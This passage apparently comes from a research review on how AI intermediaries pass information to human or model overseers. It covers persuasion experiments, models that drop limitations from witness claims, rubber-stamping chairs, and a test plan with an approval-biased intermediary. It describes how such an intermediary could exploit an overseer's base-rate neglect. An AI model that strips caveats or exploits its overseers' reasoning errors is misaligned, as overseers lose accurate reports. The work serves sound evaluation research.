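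Some of the effect came from the appearance of mathematics. In a smaller test with less information in the prompts, receivers who knew the theory accepted 80% of proposals when the calculation was correct and 56% when it was wrong. They accepted 75% when the calculation followed the same steps but used numbers unrelated to the decision. Checking the arithmetic therefore gave them only partial protection. The researchers did not measure whether accepting the proposals was right.

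The gains that Cheng and You report have a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B's stance by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. It moved Mistral 7B's stance by 1.48 points with a single message. If a receiver knew the sender's rule and started from a correct prior, its belief could not rise on average. Its stance still could, if stance didn't change in proportion to belief. But the gains are large and vary a lot between receivers, so they may mainly show how readily each receiver accepts the sender's messages.

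Cheng and You increased these gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success as it practises. The three-round gain of a small Llama model rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The smaller effect of prompts in the Crawford–Sobel game may therefore be weak evidence about how a model trained on a payoff would behave.

Lin and colleagues checked whether models could solve the games before using them to test a new theory. They ran five models on 62 problems with known solutions, and only the two reasoning models passed. The correlation between the models' answers and the theory was 0.89 for OpenAI's o3, 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, and between 0.28 and 0.49 for the three chat models.

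The researchers then tested the two successful models on repeated persuasion, which has no agreed solution. When the same party always proposed the reporting rule, o3's proposer got 0.66 out of a possible 0.67. When the parties took turns, the final proposer averaged 0.49, compared with 0.33 for each party under an equal split. Each average comes from 12 runs. The results suggest that an overseer gains by having a turn to propose the rule. However, the prompts asked for rational play, so the results show what the models can calculate rather than how they behave by default.

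### Comparisons with people

Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a laboratory test of the Crawford–Sobel game by Cai and Wang (2006), in which human senders revealed less as their interests diverged from the receiver's, but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows. The language models showed both patterns. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes how human receivers, in turn, often trust a message too much even when they know the sender's incentives.

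Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested the effect of commitment by varying the probability that senders were bound by the rule they had announced. In theory, as in the running example, greater commitment leads senders to reveal more when receivers can't check the messages and less when they can. Participants responded in both predicted directions. However, some senders seemed to overlook what commitment allowed them to do, and so revealed too much when messages were checkable and too little when they weren't. None of the language-model experiments above varies the strength of commitment.

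Language models can also misjudge evidence when they play the overseer. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave six models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey court. Where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' beliefs had a moderate correlation with those that Bayes' rule predicts. Smaller models did worse. Larger models could also follow other updating rules on request, including one in which

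$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}.$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the signal occurs for safe systems than for unsafe ones. Bayes' rule sets both exponents, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to 1. An overseer underweights the base rate if $\alpha$ is below 1 and the signal if $\beta$ is below 1.

Suppose the overseer in the running example has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$. An approval-seeking intermediary that knows this can recommend 51% of the unsafe systems instead of 43%. The overseer then approves about 65 of every 100 systems and is right 64% of the time, compared with 70% without a report. If instead $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.8, the usual "approve" signal raises the overseer's belief that a system is safe to only 0.46, so the overseer rejects every system. Whether a report helps or harms can therefore depend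 on which error the overseer makes.

### A model in the intermediary's place

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a model as an intermediary. The researchers gave eight models reports written by others and asked for a final decision or summary. The models had no stake in the outcome, so these experiments measure what an intermediary loses or distorts when it has no motive to do so.

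In one task, a model chaired a parliamentary inquiry and summarised written evidence for a committee report. The researchers rewrote two of the witnesses' claims in each inquiry so that each had two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted scope. When the models cited such a claim, they dropped both limitations 47% of the time on average, ranging from 20% (Claude Opus 5) to 65% (GLM-5.3-Flash). A prompt listing the chair's duties reduced the average to 33%, although one model didn't improve. Human annotators disagreed about what counted as a dropped limitation, and their estimates ranged from 14% to 85%, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves.

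Suppose half the claims in a set of reports come with limitations, and an intermediary drops those limitations 47% of the time. Then 32% of the claims that reach the overseer without limitations originally had some. An overseer who knows this rate can allow for it on average, but can't tell which claims are affected. The models' omissions also cast doubt on the theoretical convention, used by Arieli and colleagues, that an intermediary with nothing to gain passes on everything.

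In another task, one model acted as an area chair, who read a scientific paper and its reviews and recommended a decision. A second model then acted as the program chair, who read the same material and made the final decision. The researchers paired three vague reviews with one detailed review that argued for the paper's real outcome. The final decision followed the vague majority in 48% of cases. Models that saw only the paper disagreed with the real outcome 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 of those 48 percentage points.

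The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases, and still did in 891 of 939 when the duties prompt told it to override recommendations that merely counted votes. In theory, a strict last reviewer can improve a report without ever changing it, because earlier parties anticipate its response. Here the area chair had no reason to anticipate a response, so the high rate of agreement suggests that the program chair added little. An overseer who wants a real second check should give the reviewer a recommendation known to be flawed and see whether it objects.

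The models did much better when they could check a claim against a record. When they acted as judges and had the correct case file, they repeated a planted false statement about the case in 2.9% of rulings. They may sometimes have remembered the case instead of checking the file. With the duties prompt, the share of rulings that explicitly corrected the error rose from 9% to 25%.

### A test plan

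None of these experiments gives the intermediary a payoff of its own, and most measure messages or acceptance instead of the overseer's accuracy. A test based on the running example can include both the payoff and the accuracy measure. It needs cases whose true state is known, 30% of them safe, and an honest reporter whose log reveals the state. A language model acts as the intermediary and turns each log into a message, and an overseer then approves or rejects the system. The intermediary gets 1 for each correct decision by the overseer and $k$ for each approval, so $k$ measures its bias toward approval.

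To keep commitment constant, the intermediary first writes instructions without seeing any cases. A frozen copy of the model then follows those instructions in every case. The overseer sees the instructions and 200 earlier messages with their true states. The tester changes one condition at a time and uses the same cases throughout.

| What the tester changes | Settings | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
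| Bias, with a shared prior of 30% | $k$ = 0, 0.5 and 0.9, then 1.1 and 2 | 100% below 1, 70% above 1 |
| Share of safe systems, known to all, with $k$ = 2 | 20%, 30%, 40% | 80%, 70%, 60% |
| Overseer's prior, known to the intermediary, with $k$ = 2 and a true share of 30% | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | 77%, 70%, 62% |
| Reading rule, with the messages unchanged | Face value; rule learned from examples; overseer's own reading | Highest for a correct reading |

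The first row should show a jump because the intermediary gets $k$ for an unsafe approval but would get 1 for a correct rejection. A model that tells the truth regardless of its payoff, as most models did in the Crawford–Sobel game, would keep accuracy at 100% in the first three rows. The tester should also count approvals, since 70% accuracy could come from a persuasive intermediary that gets 60 approvals per hundred or from a useless one that gets none.

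In the last row, the tester separates information lost in the messages from information the overseer missed. For example, suppose the full logs allow 100% accuracy, the best reading rule found for the messages achieves 88%, and the overseer achieves 80%. The intermediary's messages account for at most 12 points of the loss, and the overseer's reading for at least 8. These figures are bounds because a better reading rule might recover more from the same messages, as happened with GPT-5.5's intervals. The tester should therefore also read a sample of raw messages, including mixed formats such as "7 out of 10" and "0.7".

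Before using a model as the intermediary, the tester should try scripts whose results are known in advance. An honest script should give 100% accuracy, and a silent one should give 70% accuracy with no approvals. A script that recommends every safe system and a third of the unsafe ones should give 53 approvals per hundred systems and 77% accuracy. If the measured results differ, the fault is in the overseer or the analysis.

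The tester also needs to know whether the overseer uses the messages at all. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) measures how strongly a receiver's actions depend on the messages it gets, then reassigns whole sequences of messages between runs to see how much dependence would appear by chance. In its experiments, numbers from other agents affected receivers' decisions, but random noise did not. The tester can use the same comparison for the overseer. The wording should stay constant apart from the planned changes of format, because receivers in the experiments of He and colleagues also responded to how a message looked.

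About 620 cases per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 77% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same cases in both conditions may reduce this number. The tester should then repeat the bias test with an intermediary trained on its payoff, because stating a payoff in a prompt may not change a model's behaviour much.

Changing one condition at a time can miss harmful combinations. An overseer who neglects base rates, as in the example with $\alpha = 0.8$, is right every time if an honest intermediary reveals the state, but only 64% of the time if an approval-seeking one exploits the error. The last run should therefore combine the highest bias with the worst reading error found in the earlier runs.
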